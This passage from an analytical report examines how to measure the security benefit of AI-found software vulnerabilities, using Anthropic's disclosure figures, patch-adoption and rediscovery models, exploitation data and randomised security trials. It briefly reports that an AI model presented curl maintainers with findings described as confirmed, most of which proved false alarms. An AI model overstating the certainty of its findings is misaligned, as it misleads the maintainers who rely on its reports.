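Outside firms agree with Claude much more often. Anthropic's November comparison covers 1,868 flaws, of which Claude rated 76.6% high or critical and the firms 75.5%. They gave the same rating on the full four-level scale in 88.0% of cases. But this comparison probably overstates Claude's accuracy. In May, reviewers agreed with a high or critical rating for only 69% of the flaws they found valid, compared with 96% in the November comparison. The models may have improved, but the comparison also leaves out more than two-thirds of the flaws that firms have reviewed, because it covers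 only those in the ledger. Anthropic gives priority to reporting severe flaws, so flaws that reviewers downgraded are less likely to be in the ledger.

The results can look different to a maintainer, as they did to Daniel Stenberg, the lead developer of curl, a widely used program for transferring data. In May he examined five findings that Mythos Preview had presented as confirmed. Three were false alarms, one was an ordinary bug and one was a low-severity vulnerability. By November he had received 45 more reports from Anthropic, and the curl project had published 34 of them. It had decided that 19 of those were not vulnerabilities, accepted six as low-severity vulnerabilities and not yet assessed the other nine.

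Curl accepted six of the 25 reports it had judged, or 24%. One project's result cannot represent all 680, and VulnCheck links these reports to OSS Scanner, which leaves maintainers to check them. But nearly two thirds of the reports in Anthropic's November total also went out without an outside review, so maintainers cannot use the 94.2% rate to estimate how many of those are real.

### Vendors that fix their own code

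Fixes come much faster when the organisation that finds a flaw also owns the code. Mozilla found and fixed 271 vulnerabilities in Firefox 150 while testing Mythos Preview. Customers of Claude Security, a scanning tool that Anthropic sells to businesses, used a less capable public model and patched over 2,100 vulnerabilities in the tool's first three weeks, or about 700 a week. Maintainers in Anthropic's open-source programme patched about 23 a week between May and November.

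Anthropic attributes the difference largely to who makes the fix. A company can assign its own engineers to a flaw in its own code, while an open-source fix usually depends on volunteers and on private coordination with whoever found the flaw.

The comparison is limited because Anthropic has not said how many flaws Claude Security reported to those customers or how serious they were. The 2,100 patches could be most of what the tool found or a small part of it, and many could be minor. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says It Fixed More Than 18,000 Internal Security Issues* (November 30, 2026) also omits the number of issues found and their severity. An "issue" in a company's internal systems may be something other than a software vulnerability, such as a bad setting.

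### From a released fix to an installed one

Anthropic's public record stops when the maintainer releases a patch. The next step is to measure a patch-adoption curve, the proportion of affected systems that have the fix plotted against days since its release. The curve typically rises quickly as automatic updates arrive, then flattens. Some old or forgotten machines never get the fix.

The whole curve matters, because systems are exposed for as long as they wait. If *N* systems are affected and *A*(*t*) is the proportion with the fix after *t* days, the total exposure over *T* days is

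*E* = *N* × ∫₀ᵀ (1 − *A*(*t*)) d*t*

measured in system-days. Suppose two products each run on 1,000 servers, and 90% of the servers have the fix by day 90. If the first product's customers install it on day 2, exposure over the 90 days is 10,800 system-days. If the second product's customers wait until day 60, it is 63,000. A report that 90% had installed the fix by day 90 would make the two products look equally safe.

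Vendors can often measure adoption of a fix from their update servers. Outsiders can scan the internet for servers that reveal their software version, though this misses machines behind firewalls. Download counts are weaker evidence, because someone may download a new version of a library without building it into a product.

Organisations are slow to fix flaws that attackers are already using. For its 2026 annual breach report, Verizon analysed data from more than 13,000 organisations on flaws in the US government's catalogue of known exploited vulnerabilities. *Vulnerability Exploitation Is Now the #1 Way Attackers Get In*, by the security company Simulint, summarises the results. Organisations had fully fixed only 26% of these flaws, down from 38% a year earlier, and the median time to fix one was 43 days. Even in the best-run programmes, 60 to 70% were still open after a week. After 28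 days, 35% were open, or about 184 million separate instances.

These figures cannot all come from one adoption curve. If only 35% of flaws were still open after 28 days, more than half had closed by then, so the median could not be 43 days. Verizon probably used different units for different figures. An organisation that patches 99 of its 100 servers has closed 99% of the instances but has not fully remediated the flaw. Adoption rates are comparable only if they use the same unit, whether machines, flaws or organisations.

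Multiplying Anthropic's 629 patches by Verizon's 26% also wouldn't give a reliable count of installed fixes, because Verizon's figures cover flaws under active attack, which security teams have the strongest reason to patch. Most of Anthropic's findings are less urgent, so adoption could be slower. But adoption may be far higher than 26% for a browser that updates itself.

### Following dated cohorts

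A programme can avoid most of these errors by following dated cohorts. A cohort is a group of flaws that it reported in the same period, such as a month, with similar severity. For each cohort *c*, the fix rate after *d* days is

*F*(*c*, *d*) = flaws fixed within *d* days of the report ÷ all flaws in the cohort

A fix rate calculated from running totals mixes old reports with new ones that maintainers haven't had time to fix. Suppose a programme reports 100 flaws in January, and maintainers fix 30 within 90 days. It reports another 100 in April, and they fix 45 within 90 days. In early July it reports 800 more, and a week later maintainers have fixed five of them. The overall fix rate is now 8% (80 of 1,000), even though the 90-day rate rose from 30% for the January reports to 45% for the April ones. The July reports are too recent to have a 90-day rate.

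Anthropic's published totals leave a wide range of possible fix rates for its early reports. At the May count, maintainers had patched 97 of the 1,596 flaws. By November they had patched 629 flaws from all periods. The May group's fix rate was therefore still 6% if none of the additional patches belonged to it, and 39% if all of them did. The upper limit would rise to 59% if a third of the 1,596 were duplicates, and patches that Anthropic has not noticed could raise it further. The number of fixes within 90 days of each report would be far more informative, and Anthropic could calculate it from the dates in its records.

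Cohorts also help readers interpret average repair times. Anthropic's two-week average for patching severe flaws dates from May, when maintainers had patched only 14% of those reported. If the average covers only patched flaws, it leaves out the slow cases and is too low.

The Kaplan–Meier method can estimate the share of reported flaws fixed within 90 days even when some reports are more recent than that. Medical researchers use it when some patients joined a study too recently to follow for the full period. Suppose 100 reports are all at least 30 days old, and maintainers fixed 20 of the flaws in the first 30 days. Of the remaining 80, 50 are too recent to follow further. Maintainers fixed 15 of the other 30 by day 90. The estimated proportion still open after 90 days is 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4, so the estimated fix rate is 60%. Dividing the 35 known fixes by all 100 reports would give 35%. The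 method assumes that maintainers will fix recent reports as quickly as earlier ones, which may be false if the volume of reports is rising.

A ledger needs a few specific pieces of information to support this kind of analysis.

| Problem | Effect on the count | What to record |
|---|---|---|
| Mixed severities | Reporting more minor flaws lowers the fix rate | A severity rating from the same kind of assessor for every flaw |
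| Unripe cohorts | Recent reports lower the fix rate | The date of each report and each fix |
| Bulk updates | Fixes seem to arrive all at once, or not at all | The date the maintainer released the fix, separate from the date of the ledger update |
| Duplicates | One flaw counts as several valid findings | One identifier per flaw, linked to every report of it |

Dates also show that some fixes were not due to the programme. By Garrity's count, 18 of the fixes in the September ledger came before Anthropic's report.

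Anthropic's new disclosure rules will make the date of each count more important in 2027. IT之家's *AI找漏洞太快* (2026), from a Chinese technology site, reports that maintainers have a final 30 days to fix high and critical flaws that are already past the old deadline. From January 1, Anthropic will publish the details of those that remain unfixed. Many entries could change at once, and someone comparing the December and January totals could mistake this for a change in the programme's results. Anthropic will also publish full technical details 30 days after a patch, rather than 45. If the median repair time is similar to the 43 days in Verizon's data, many users would still be exposed when the details are published.

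The last step is to multiply the number of fixes by their average adoption rate. Suppose a programme reports 100 flaws in June, maintainers fix 40 within 90 days, and an average of 70% of affected systems have each fix installed 90 days after its release. Those 100 reports have then produced the equivalent of 28 fully installed fixes. The programme should also report how many systems were involved, because a fix on ten machines would otherwise count the same as one on ten million.

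## Estimating how much harm one fix prevents

A programme that has produced the equivalent of 28 installed fixes may have prevented a disaster or no harm at all. A fix prevents an attack only if attackers would have found the flaw before another defender did. Härtig, Hamann and Roitzsch (2010) modelled the search for bugs as a race between competing parties to compare open and closed source code. A simpler version of that model is enough to estimate roughly how much harm a fix prevents.

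### A race between attackers and other defenders

Imagine that the AI system had never found a particular flaw. Attackers would find it at some rate *a* per year and other defenders at a rate *d*, where a rate of 0.01 means about a 1% chance in a year. The chance that nobody has found the flaw after *t* years is e^(−(*a* + *d*)*t*). In the next short interval Δ*t*, attackers have a chance of *a* × Δ*t* of finding it. Multiplying these two chances, and adding up the results from now until year *T*, gives the chance that attackers get there first:

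*p* = *a*/(*a* + *d*) × (1 − e^(−(*a* + *d*)*T*))

The first factor is the share of races that attackers win. The second is the chance that anyone finds the flaw within *T* years, where *T* might be the time the software will stay in use.

With illustrative values of *a* = 0.01, *d* = 0.20 and *T* = 3, the chance that someone finds a given flaw within three years is 46.7%. When someone does, attackers are first 4.8% of the time. The product is about 2.2%, so about 22 of every 1,000 fixes close a flaw that attackers would otherwise have found first within three years. If 60% of affected systems install each fix, the protection is equivalent to closing about 13 of those flaws on every system.

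The expected harm avoided by one fix is then

*H* = *p* × *N* × *c* × *A* × *L*

where *N* is the number of exposed systems, *c* the share of them that attackers would have compromised, *A* the share that install the fix in time, and *L* the average loss per compromised system. Suppose 10,000 servers are exposed, attackers would compromise 1% of them, 60% install the fix, and each compromise costs $20,000. The fix is worth about $27,000 on average. Nearly all such fixes prevent nothing, and about one in 45 prevents $1.2 million in losses. The calculation assumes that the servers that install the fix are as likely to be targets as those that don't, which is optimistic if careless owners are also easier victims.

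Over three years, the result is almost proportional to *a*. If *a* is 0.03 instead of 0.01, 1,000 fixes pre-empt about 65 flaws instead of 22. The result is much less sensitive to a fall in *d*. If no other defender were looking, the number would rise only from 22 to 30. *a* is the harder rate to measure, because attackers don't announce what they find.

The formula also treats every flaw as equally attractive, but attackers look hardest where they have the most to gain. Using averages can therefore give a badly wrong total. Suppose 100 of 1,000 flaws are in important systems, where attackers would succeed 11% of the time and cause a $10 million loss per flaw. For the other 900, the chance is 1.2% and the loss is $100,000. The expected loss is about $111 million, but multiplying the average chance by the average loss and the number of flaws gives only about $24 million. An evaluator should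 estimate each class of flaw separately and add up the results.

### Rescorla's case against looking for flaws

Finding and fixing a flaw can itself lead to attacks, because publication tells attackers about it. Rescorla, in *Is finding security holes a good idea?*, a workshop paper from 2004, asked whether the benefit outweighs that cost. Let *C*₁ be the cost of secret attacks before a flaw becomes public, *C*₂ the cost of attacks afterwards, and *r* the chance that attackers would rediscover the flaw if its finder kept quiet. Disclosure costs *C*₂ for certain. Silence costs nothing if nobody rediscovers the flaw, and *C*₁ + *C*₂ if attackers do. Disclosure therefore reduces the expected cost only if

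*r* × (*C*₁ + *C*₂) > *C*₂

If *r* is 20%, the secret attacks would have to do more than four times as much harm as the public ones. Rescorla thought this unlikely because few attackers know about a secret flaw, and heavy use would alert defenders. After publication, many more attackers know about the flaw, and users are slow to install the patch.

To estimate *r*, Rescorla looked at how quickly people found flaws in software as it aged. If they were using up a limited supply, the rate should have fallen. He found no reliable decline in Windows NT 4.0, Solaris 2.5.1, FreeBSD 4.0 or Red Hat Linux 7.0, as one would expect if the supply were so large that two people rarely found the same flaw. The reading most favourable to flaw-hunting gave a half-life of about 2.5 years, meaning people would find half of the existing flaws in that time. Even on that reading, Rescorla argued, disclosure mostly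 brought forward attacks that would otherwise have come later.

Ozment and Schechter answered with better data in *Milk or Wine* (2006). They could date each flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system whose developers gave unusual priority to security, because it has a public history of every change to its code. For flaws already present in 1998, the estimated rate of reports fell from 0.051 to 0.024 a day over seven and a half years, and their model implied that people had found about two-thirds of these flaws. Shi, Zou and colleagues later extended the OpenBSD data to 22 years in *Does OpenBSD and Firefox's Security Improve with Time?* and again found that the system became more secure.

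The OpenBSD results are good evidence that hunting for flaws can deplete the supply. But Ozment and Schechter could not measure how hard people were looking, so part of the decline may have come from people losing interest in old code. Depletion was also slow, since the median flaw took at least 2.6 years to surface. These lifetimes give a rough check on the example above, where a combined rate of 0.21 a year implies a half-life of 3.3 years, but they do not show how much of that rate comes from attackers and how much from defenders.

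Rescorla limited his argument mainly to the routine publication of flaws of known types, and conceded that automatic discovery "may very well be worthwhile". He also agreed that faster patching would strengthen the case for disclosure, and that the balance might change if vendors could fix flaws without revealing them. Some AI scanning meets that last condition. If a company finds a flaw before it releases the software, no user runs the flawed version, and *C*₂ is zero. For a library already widely used, *C*₂ may be higher than it was in 2004, because attackers can now work backwards from a patch to the flaw much faster. *H* leaves out the attacks that a patch provokes, so it is a gross benefit.

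### How often someone else finds the same flaw

In a mailing-list reply, Rescorla (2004) called the extent of rediscovery an open question that needed more study. In *The Likelihood of Vulnerability Rediscovery and the Social Utility of Vulnerability Hunting*, Ozment (2005) found that Microsoft's security bulletins credited more than one independent finder for 14 of the 182 flaws with named finders, or 7.7%. The count covers only the time Microsoft took to prepare each patch, usually under three months, and leaves out any finder Microsoft did not credit.

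Ozment argued that people do not find flaws at random, because they use similar tools and concentrate on the small parts of a program that matter most for security. When someone describes a new type of mistake, many people look for it in the same popular products. In late 2004, for example, 22 flaws came to light in graphics libraries within about three months.

Two larger studies in 2017 gave different answers. The research organisation RAND obtained more than 200 zero-day flaws that their holders had kept secret. It estimated a 5.7% chance per year that someone else would find and disclose such a flaw, according to CyberScoop. The chance was below 1% for the first 90 days, according to Lawfare's *Adding Data to the VEP Debate*.

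Herr, Schneier and Morris (2017), in *Taking Stock*, examined 2,679 flaws, nearly all of high or critical severity, and found that 12.7% had been reported independently by at least two parties. The rate was 10.8% for Chrome, 14.0% for Firefox, 21.9% for Android and 3.5% for OpenSSL, but OpenSSL's records were incomplete. Those records list one finder for the Heartbleed flaw, which two groups found within days of each other after it had gone unnoticed for years. These figures are from the October 2017 revision. In the July version, Herr and colleagues had counted some repeat reports by Google's own testing software as independent discoveries.

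The samples probably explain much of the difference. RAND studied flaws that people had hoarded, while Herr and colleagues studied flaws that people had reported to vendors. The two studies also cover different periods. Herr and colleagues could observe rediscovery only until the vendor released a patch, because after that nobody has much reason to report the flaw again. In Chrome and Android, more than 60% of the rediscoveries they recorded came within a month of the first report, so their 12.7% is not a steady yearly rate.

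Rediscovery may also depend on how severe a flaw is. Bugcrowd, a company that runs reward programmes for reporting flaws, told Herr and colleagues that people rediscovered 16.9% of the most severe flaws reported through its programmes but 28.1% of those in the next tier. Severe flaws may be harder to find, in which case a *d* based on all flaws is too high for the most severe ones.

None of these figures measures *a*. RAND counted flaws that became public, and Lawfare noted that critics of secrecy worry more about adversaries who find a flaw and keep quiet. Herr and colleagues likewise expected their method to miss rediscoveries by criminals. A leak of hacking tools from the US National Security Agency gave one glimpse of secret rediscovery. Somebody else had already used one of five serious flaws in the leak to carry out attacks, and the vendor had patched it. Herr and colleagues warned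 against treating this 20% as a general rate, because outsiders don't know how many other flaws the agency held.

By 2026, AI had made duplicate bug reports much more common in some projects. In a mailing-list message that May, Douglas Bagnall, a developer of the file-sharing software Samba, estimated that "maybe a third" of valid security bugs were reported more than once (Bagnall (2026), in *Re: Coordinated Disclosure in the LLM Age*). In the same discussion, Greg KH (2026), who works on the Linux kernel, said that different groups were reporting the same problem within the few days it takes to merge a fix. Another participant argued that everyone should treat a flaw found by a language model as already public.

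Project Glasswing's September ledger offers more direct evidence. Eighteen of the fixes it lists, or 9%, were made before Anthropic reported the flaw. Garrity expects such cases to become more common as unreported findings age. The true overlap between Anthropic's findings and other people's is probably larger than 9%, because once Anthropic's report has led to a fix, nobody can observe whether someone else would have found the flaw a month later.

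### Why easy rediscovery can raise or lower the value of a find

An AI system deserves less credit for finding a flaw first if other defenders would soon have found it, and more if attackers would soon have found it. A high rate of duplicate reports is evidence that defenders can repeat the find, and that attackers with similar tools could too.

Bagnall's estimate suggests how large the two effects might be. If a third of Samba's valid bugs are reported again within a 90-day disclosure window, other people are finding each one at a rate of about 1.6 times a year, eight times the *d* in the original example. Bagnall did not give a window, so the 90 days is an assumption.

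| Situation | *a* | *d* | Flaws pre-empted per 1,000 fixes in three years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original example | 0.01 | 0.20 | 22 |
| Only other defenders become eight times faster | 0.01 | 1.60 | 6 |
| Only attackers become eight times faster | 0.08 | 0.20 | 162 |
| Both become eight times faster | 0.08 | 1.60 | 47 |

The same number of fixes could therefore prevent a quarter as much harm as before or seven times as much, depending on who has access to the new tools. When both sides speed up equally, attackers still win 4.8% of races, but someone now finds nearly every flaw within three years.

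Delay also matters more when flaws are found faster. At the combined rate of 1.68 a year in the last row, someone else would find 57% of the flaws within six months, so a finding that waits that long for review loses more than half of its expected value before the maintainer sees it.

If access to a powerful model is restricted and only that model can find a certain flaw, both *a* and *d* stay low until attackers and other defenders get a similar model. Much of the benefit of fixing the flaw comes after that, so an estimate that covers only the first year will miss it.

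### How many AI-found flaws attackers have used

Actual attacks might be a better guide than rediscovery. In *State of Exploitation 1H-2026*, Garrity (2026) checked 1,061 flaws credited to AI-assisted discovery against VulnCheck's list of exploited vulnerabilities and found that attackers had used 14 of them, or 1.3%. Garrity compared this with 1.4% for all vulnerabilities and concluded that AI-found flaws did not seem inherently more likely to be attacked.

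In *Don't Judge an AI-Discovered CVE by Its Category*, a post for the security company Securin, Verma (2026) used a smaller sample and reached a different conclusion. Attackers had used four of 185 AI-found flaws (2.16%), compared with 208 of the 40,323 CVEs published so far in 2026 (0.52%). Working attack code was publicly available for 15.6% of the AI-found flaws and 4.1% of the rest.

Much of this disagreement comes from the baselines. Garrity got 1.4% by dividing the 495 flaws that VulnCheck added to its list in the first half of 2026 by the number of CVEs published in those six months. But some of the 495 were older flaws that attackers had only just started to use. Of the roughly 35,000 CVEs published in that period, about 200 (0.6%) were attacked within 31 days of publication, which is close to Verma's baseline. Garrity's 1.3% is also about double that rate, although some of his AI-found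 flaws may have been public for longer than 31 days.

Neither sample is conclusive. Verma's has only four exploited flaws, so the true exploitation rate could plausibly be anywhere from 0.6% to 5.4%. Securin sells help with prioritising vulnerabilities, and its post gives the sample size as both 186 and 185. More importantly, the AI-found flaws include several in Windows and one in the web server nginx. Attackers would study flaws in such popular software no matter who found them.

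Both companies measured what happened after publication, so even a precise rate would not show how often attackers would have used these flaws if AI had not found them. The observed rate can be too low, because patches stopped some attacks, or too high, because attackers learned from publication about flaws they might never have found. According to Verma, 37 different public exploits for the nginx flaw appeared in little more than a week after its disclosure, but they are little evidence of whether anyone would have found the flaw independently.

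The counts are also early. Among the flaws VulnCheck added to its list in the first half of 2026, the median time from publication to known exploitation was 80 days. Garrity warns that evidence of attacks often surfaces much later, so the count of 14 will probably grow.

Attacks that begin before publication are a better guide to *a*. Of the 495 newly listed flaws, about 116 (23.4%) showed signs of exploitation on or before the day the CVE was published. Those 116 are about 0.3% of the CVEs published in the period. If attackers find only 0.3% of flaws first and the combined rate is still 0.21 a year, *a* is about 0.0007, and 1,000 fixes pre-empt one or two flaws in three years rather than 22.

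That estimate is probably too low for important software, because investigators miss some secret attacks and the CVE list includes many small programs that few attackers care about. If investigators notice only one in ten secret attacks, 1,000 fixes prevent attacks on about 15 flaws. But the calculation suggests that the 22 in the original example is high for a typical flaw. For an ordinary mix of flaws, the estimate should range from about one to several dozen per 1,000 fixes, and nobody yet has the data to narrow that range much.

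### Predicting attacks on published flaws

Security teams face an easier problem once a flaw is public. They need to know how likely an attack is if they don't install the patch, and they can learn from thousands of earlier cases. The Exploit Prediction Scoring System (EPSS), which the security association FIRST maintains, estimates the probability that someone will observe attempts to exploit each published CVE within the next 30 days. FIRST updates the scores daily with a statistical model trained on past attacks and on information such as the type of software and whether attack code is public.

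A company can add the scores together. If it has 1,000 unpatched flaws with an average score of 0.01, it should expect attackers to target about ten of them somewhere in the world over the next month. The company may not be among the victims, so the total doesn't forecast its own breaches. EPSS also doesn't measure *a*, since a flaw gets a score only after it has a CVE number.

A model trained on past attacks may also score AI-found flaws inaccurately. In Verma's data, about half of the weaknesses behind AI-found flaws involved memory corruption, in which a program reads or writes the wrong part of memory, compared with about a tenth among flaws with public attack code. Verma argues that teams relying on past patterns may therefore give AI-found flaws too low a priority. The argument is plausible, but four exploited flaws are too few to show that any particular scoring system scores AI-found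 flaws inaccurately.

### The case-control method

A second approach estimates how much risk a team removes by patching a whole class of flaws. Allodi and Massacci (2013), in *My Software has a Vulnerability, should I Worry?*, adapted the case-control method, which medical researchers used to link smoking with lung cancer. Those researchers compare people who have a disease (the cases) with similar people who do not (the controls), and check whether a suspected cause is more common among the cases.

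Allodi and Massacci treated exploitation as the disease. Their cases were 1,277 flaws that the security company Symantec had seen in real attacks. The suspected risk factor was a flaw's score in the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which rates severity from 0 to 10. The US government told organisations to use these scores when deciding what to patch first.

A simple comparison could mislead because the flaws in Symantec's records differ from other flaws in many ways. For example, Symantec may not monitor obscure software. Allodi and Massacci therefore drew samples that matched the exploited flaws in their mix of technical effects, such as whether an attacker could read or alter data. They sampled from three sources and repeated the process 400 times. For each sample, they compared how often attackers had used flaws that scored at least 6 and flaws that scored lower.

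| Source of the flaws | Exploited, score 6 or above | Exploited, score below 6 | Difference in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| US National Vulnerability Database | 5.0% | 1.4% | 3.5 |
| Public collection of attack code | 11.8% | 1.3% | 10.5 |
| Attack kits sold on the black market | 81.7% | 20.0% | 61.7 |

The figures are medians across the samples, so the columns do not subtract exactly. Allodi and Massacci interpret the last column as the reduction in risk from patching the higher-scoring group. By that measure, patching 1,000 higher-scoring flaws from the national database instead of 1,000 lower-scoring ones fixes about 35 more flaws that attackers use. Among flaws with public attack code, the difference is about 105.

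Allodi and Massacci concluded that severity scores alone are a poor basis for deciding what to patch. In the national database, higher-scoring flaws were more than three times as likely to be exploited as lower-scoring ones, but the absolute difference was small because few flaws in either group were attacked. The scores also produced many false alarms, since roughly three-quarters of the unexploited flaws in the matched samples scored 6 or above. It was far more informative to know whether criminals were selling an exploit for the flaw.

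The results are from 2013, and Symantec's records miss most attacks aimed at a single organisation. A difference in risk equals the harm avoided by patching only if the patch works and attackers do not switch to another flaw.

The same method could resolve much of the disagreement between Garrity and Verma. Researchers could match each AI-found flaw with human-found flaws of similar severity in the same program, published in the same month. If attackers still used the AI-found flaws twice as often, the software's popularity could not be the reason. Such a study would help a hospital decide which patches to install first, but it would not show what the AI system's original discovery was worth, because all the matched flaws would already be public.

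## Finding a comparison: trials, staggered access and incident data

Estimating harm prevented one fix at a time requires guesses about attackers that could be wrong by a factor of ten or more. A more direct approach is to compare the losses of organisations that have an AI tool with the losses of similar organisations that don't. This removes the need to guess how often attackers would have found each flaw, because the comparison group's losses already reflect it. However, it is hard to find a comparison group that is similar enough and large enough.

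### Random assignment

In a randomised trial, chance decides who gets the tool. A government could draw lots to choose which 500 of 1,000 hospitals get an AI system that finds and patches software flaws, then compare attacks on the two groups over the next year. The lottery makes the groups alike on average in budget, staff and attractiveness to criminals, as well as in characteristics nobody has recorded.

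The trial still assumes that the control hospitals don't get an equivalent tool elsewhere, and that protecting one hospital doesn't change the risk to another. Researchers can check the first assumption by recording what software the control hospitals use. They can check the second by giving the tool to a larger share of hospitals in some regions than in others, then comparing how hospitals without it fare across those regions. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* recommends choosing the unit of randomisation to account for such spillovers. For example, hospitals that share an IT team should all be in the same group.

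Defenders who don't use AI, and could serve as a control group, are becoming harder to find. Elastic's *2026 SANS SOC Survey* (2026), a security vendor's summary of an industry survey, reports that 79% of security operations centres (the teams that investigate alerts) now use AI tools. A trial in late 2026 would therefore mostly measure what a new tool adds to the AI defenders already have, and that smaller effect is harder to detect.

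A stepped-wedge trial gives every participant the tool, but in random order. A health service that can set up ten hospitals a month could draw lots to decide when each of its 60 hospitals joins, and use those still waiting as the comparison group. This design suits a tool that managers have already decided to buy. More hospitals use the tool in later months, so the analysis must separate its effect from other changes over time, such as the arrival of a new ransomware gang. The analysis assumes that those changes affect early and late joiners alike, and that waiting hospitals don't put off other security work because the tool is coming. One test is to look for a change in incidents just before each hospital joins, which the tool could not have caused. The vendor may also update the AI model halfway through the trial. The guidelines recommend fixing the model version, but a hospital may not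 want to spend a year with an outdated one.

### How many organisations a trial needs

Serious incidents are rare, so a trial that counts them has to be very large. Let *p*₁ be the share of organisations that suffer an incident without the tool and *p*₂ the share with it. The number needed in each group is approximately

*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] ÷ (*p*₁ − *p*₂)²

The 1.96 limits the chance of a false positive to 5%. The 0.84 sets the trial's power, the chance of detecting the effect if it is real, at 80%. Suppose 2% of organisations suffer a serious incident each year and the tool cuts this to 1.5%. The squared term is 7.84, the bracket is 0.0344 and the divisor is 0.000025, so *n* is about 10,800 organisations per group. The trial therefore needs about 21,600 organisations in total, with roughly 216 incidents expected in the group without the tool and 162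 in the group with it.

Realistic conditions increase the required sample size. The guidelines recommend a false-positive limit of 0.5% for new causal claims, which raises *n* to about 18,300. If 30% of the control group gets an equally good tool elsewhere, its rate falls to 1.85%, and the trial needs about 21,100 organisations in each group even at the ordinary 5% limit.

Researchers can shrink the trial by choosing a more common outcome. Each row below assumes the tool reduces risk by about a quarter, and the rates are illustrative.

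| Outcome | Without the tool | With the tool | Organisations per group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious incident within one year | 2% | 1.5% | 10,800 |
| Serious incident within three years | 5.9% | 4.4% | 3,700 |
| At least one compromised account within one year | 20% | 15% | 900 |
| Simulated attack succeeds | 60% | 45% | 170 |

A three-year trial would probably end after the AI model it tested had been replaced by its maker. Compromised accounts are a surrogate for serious losses, since most of them never lead to one. Counting accounts instead of organisations would add less information than it seems to, because accounts in one organisation share the same defences.

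In a simulated attack, hired testers try to break into a real network or a replica of one. This shows how well the network resists a particular attack, but estimating harm also requires knowing how often real attackers would try. Simulations are most useful early in testing. *Governing AI-Assisted Security Operations* (2026) proposes a series of tests in which a tool must first detect planted attacks under controlled conditions, then work in a supervised "shadow" pilot, and only then go into limited live use.

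Insurers could recruit enough customers for the largest version of the trial by pooling them, provided they agreed on what counts as an incident. An insurer can offer a tool but usually can't force customers to install it. If only half of the customers offered the tool install it, the difference between the groups halves, and the trial needs about 46,000 customers in each group. A trial would need fewer customers if it recruited those who already want the tool and randomised which of them get it first. No trial could be large enough for an event as rare as an engineered pandemic, so evaluators have to rely on modelled estimates of deaths averted.

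### What security trials have found

The phishing trial at UC San Diego Health is a good example of a large security experiment with a common outcome. In *Understanding the Efficacy of Phishing Training in Practice*, Ho, Mirian and colleagues (2025) analysed eight months of simulated phishing emails sent to 19,789 employees. The hospital system randomly assigned staff to one of four kinds of training or to a control group. After clicking on a bad link, staff in the training groups saw a lesson about phishing, and those in the control group saw an error page. Each group had about 3,950 people, more than the 2,693 needed for a 90% chance of detecting a five-point difference.

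On average, the trained groups' failure rate was only 1.7 percentage points lower than the control group's. The choice of email mattered far more. About 1.8% of recipients clicked on a fake message about their Outlook password, compared with 30.8% for one about vacation policy. A company that sent the vacation email before its training and the password email after could report a 29-point improvement even if the training had done nothing.

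People who completed interactive lessons were 19% less likely to click on a later phishing email, but Ho and colleagues caution that this may be a selection effect. The lessons were offered at random, but employees chose whether to finish them, and conscientious people may both finish lessons and avoid bad links. *Phishing in Organizations* (Lain, Kostiainen and Čapkun, 2021) reports an earlier 15-month experiment with more than 14,000 employees of one company, which found that this kind of training did not make them more resistant. Both experiments measured clicks on harmless emails rather than breaches.

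Two experiments from 2016 tested whether telling people about a flaw gets it fixed. *Hey You Have a Problem*, one of the two, randomly assigned 44,790 vulnerable websites to a control group or to one of four groups notified through different channels. Most of the sites had known flaws in WordPress, a popular website system. After about a month, 25.8% of the notified WordPress sites were no longer exploitable, compared with 23.3% of those in the control group. The notifications accounted for only about a tenth of the fixes at notified sites, and ordinary software updates explain most of the rest.

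The emails made a much bigger difference for the 925 sites with flaws that no standard update would repair. Owners or their suppliers fixed 12.6% of the notified sites but only 2.2% of the controls. Part of that gap was luck, because one supplier fixed a component shared by nine of the repaired sites, and none of them happened to be in the control group. But one administrator warned about a single site fixed several, which would make the emails look less effective if any of the others were controls.

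Delivery was the main obstacle, since only 5.8% of the reports were confirmed to have reached anyone. The researchers still compared everyone they had tried to notify with the control group, which is called intention-to-treat analysis. A trial of an AI tool should do the same, keeping organisations that receive the tool but never switch it on in the treatment group. Leaving them out would compare the most diligent members of one group with everyone in the other.

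Li, Durumeric and colleagues (2016), in *You've Got Vulnerability*, ran a similar experiment with network operators whose systems included exposed industrial controls and misconfigured firewalls. The most effective method, a detailed message sent directly to the operator, led an additional 11% of contacts to act compared with the control group. Most contacts still did nothing, and reminders did not help. These results are a reason to doubt that AI-generated flaw reports will lead to fixes on their own, although reports that include a tested patch might do better.

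Microsoft has run several randomised trials of its own AI security tools, and they measure speed and accuracy. *Randomized Controlled Trials for Security Copilot for IT Administrators* (Bono and Xu, 2024) found that administrators with the company's AI assistant were 34.53% more accurate and 29.79% faster. In *Randomized Controlled Trials for Conditional Access Optimization Agent* (Bono, Cheng and Lozano, 2025), 162 freelance administrators did tasks such as finding gaps in the rules that control who can sign in. Those with Microsoft's agent were 48% more accurate and took 43% less time to reach the same accuracy. The control group could use other AI tools, so the trial measured what the agent added to them, though only in a simulated organisation.

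The most informative of these trials tested an agent that sorts emails reported as phishing. In *Randomized Controlled Trials for Phishing Triage Agent*, Bono (2025) randomly assigned 167 analysts to three groups, one of which worked without the agent. Analysts with the agent found 6.5 times as many malicious emails per minute. Most of the gain came from letting the agent close the emails it classified as harmless, so that nobody had to read them.

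The 6.5 figure assumes that the agent makes no mistakes, as was the case on the 93 emails in the trial's original sample. Microsoft measured the agent's accuracy at about 80% on larger samples, which lowers the gain to about five times. At that accuracy, analysts working with the agent caught 70% of malicious emails, compared with 79% for analysts working alone. After adjustment for experience, the gap was four points and not statistically significant. Bono concludes that the agent's productivity gains imply no loss of protection, but the trial was too small to rule one out. The agent's mistakes also misled analysts, who missed 46% of malicious emails when they saw that the agent had wrongly cleared them, compared with 17% in the control group. A company might therefore process its queue much faster and still let through as many attacks as before, or more.

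Other recent studies have similar limits, and none of them measured whether AI reduced breaches. Cloud Security Alliance's *Beyond the Hype* (2025) reports that analysts using a tool from the company Dropzone AI investigated simulated alerts 45–61% faster and with 22–29% higher accuracy. The study randomly assigned more than 140 analysts but used only two main scenarios, according to IT Brief New Zealand. *It is Not Yet Another Tool* (2026) followed an AI assistant in a university's live security centre for about fourteen months, a more realistic setting, but had no control group. RAND's randomised trial for the UK AI Security Institute, described in *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks*, had 157 participants but tested how much AI helps attackers.

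### Comparisons without random assignment

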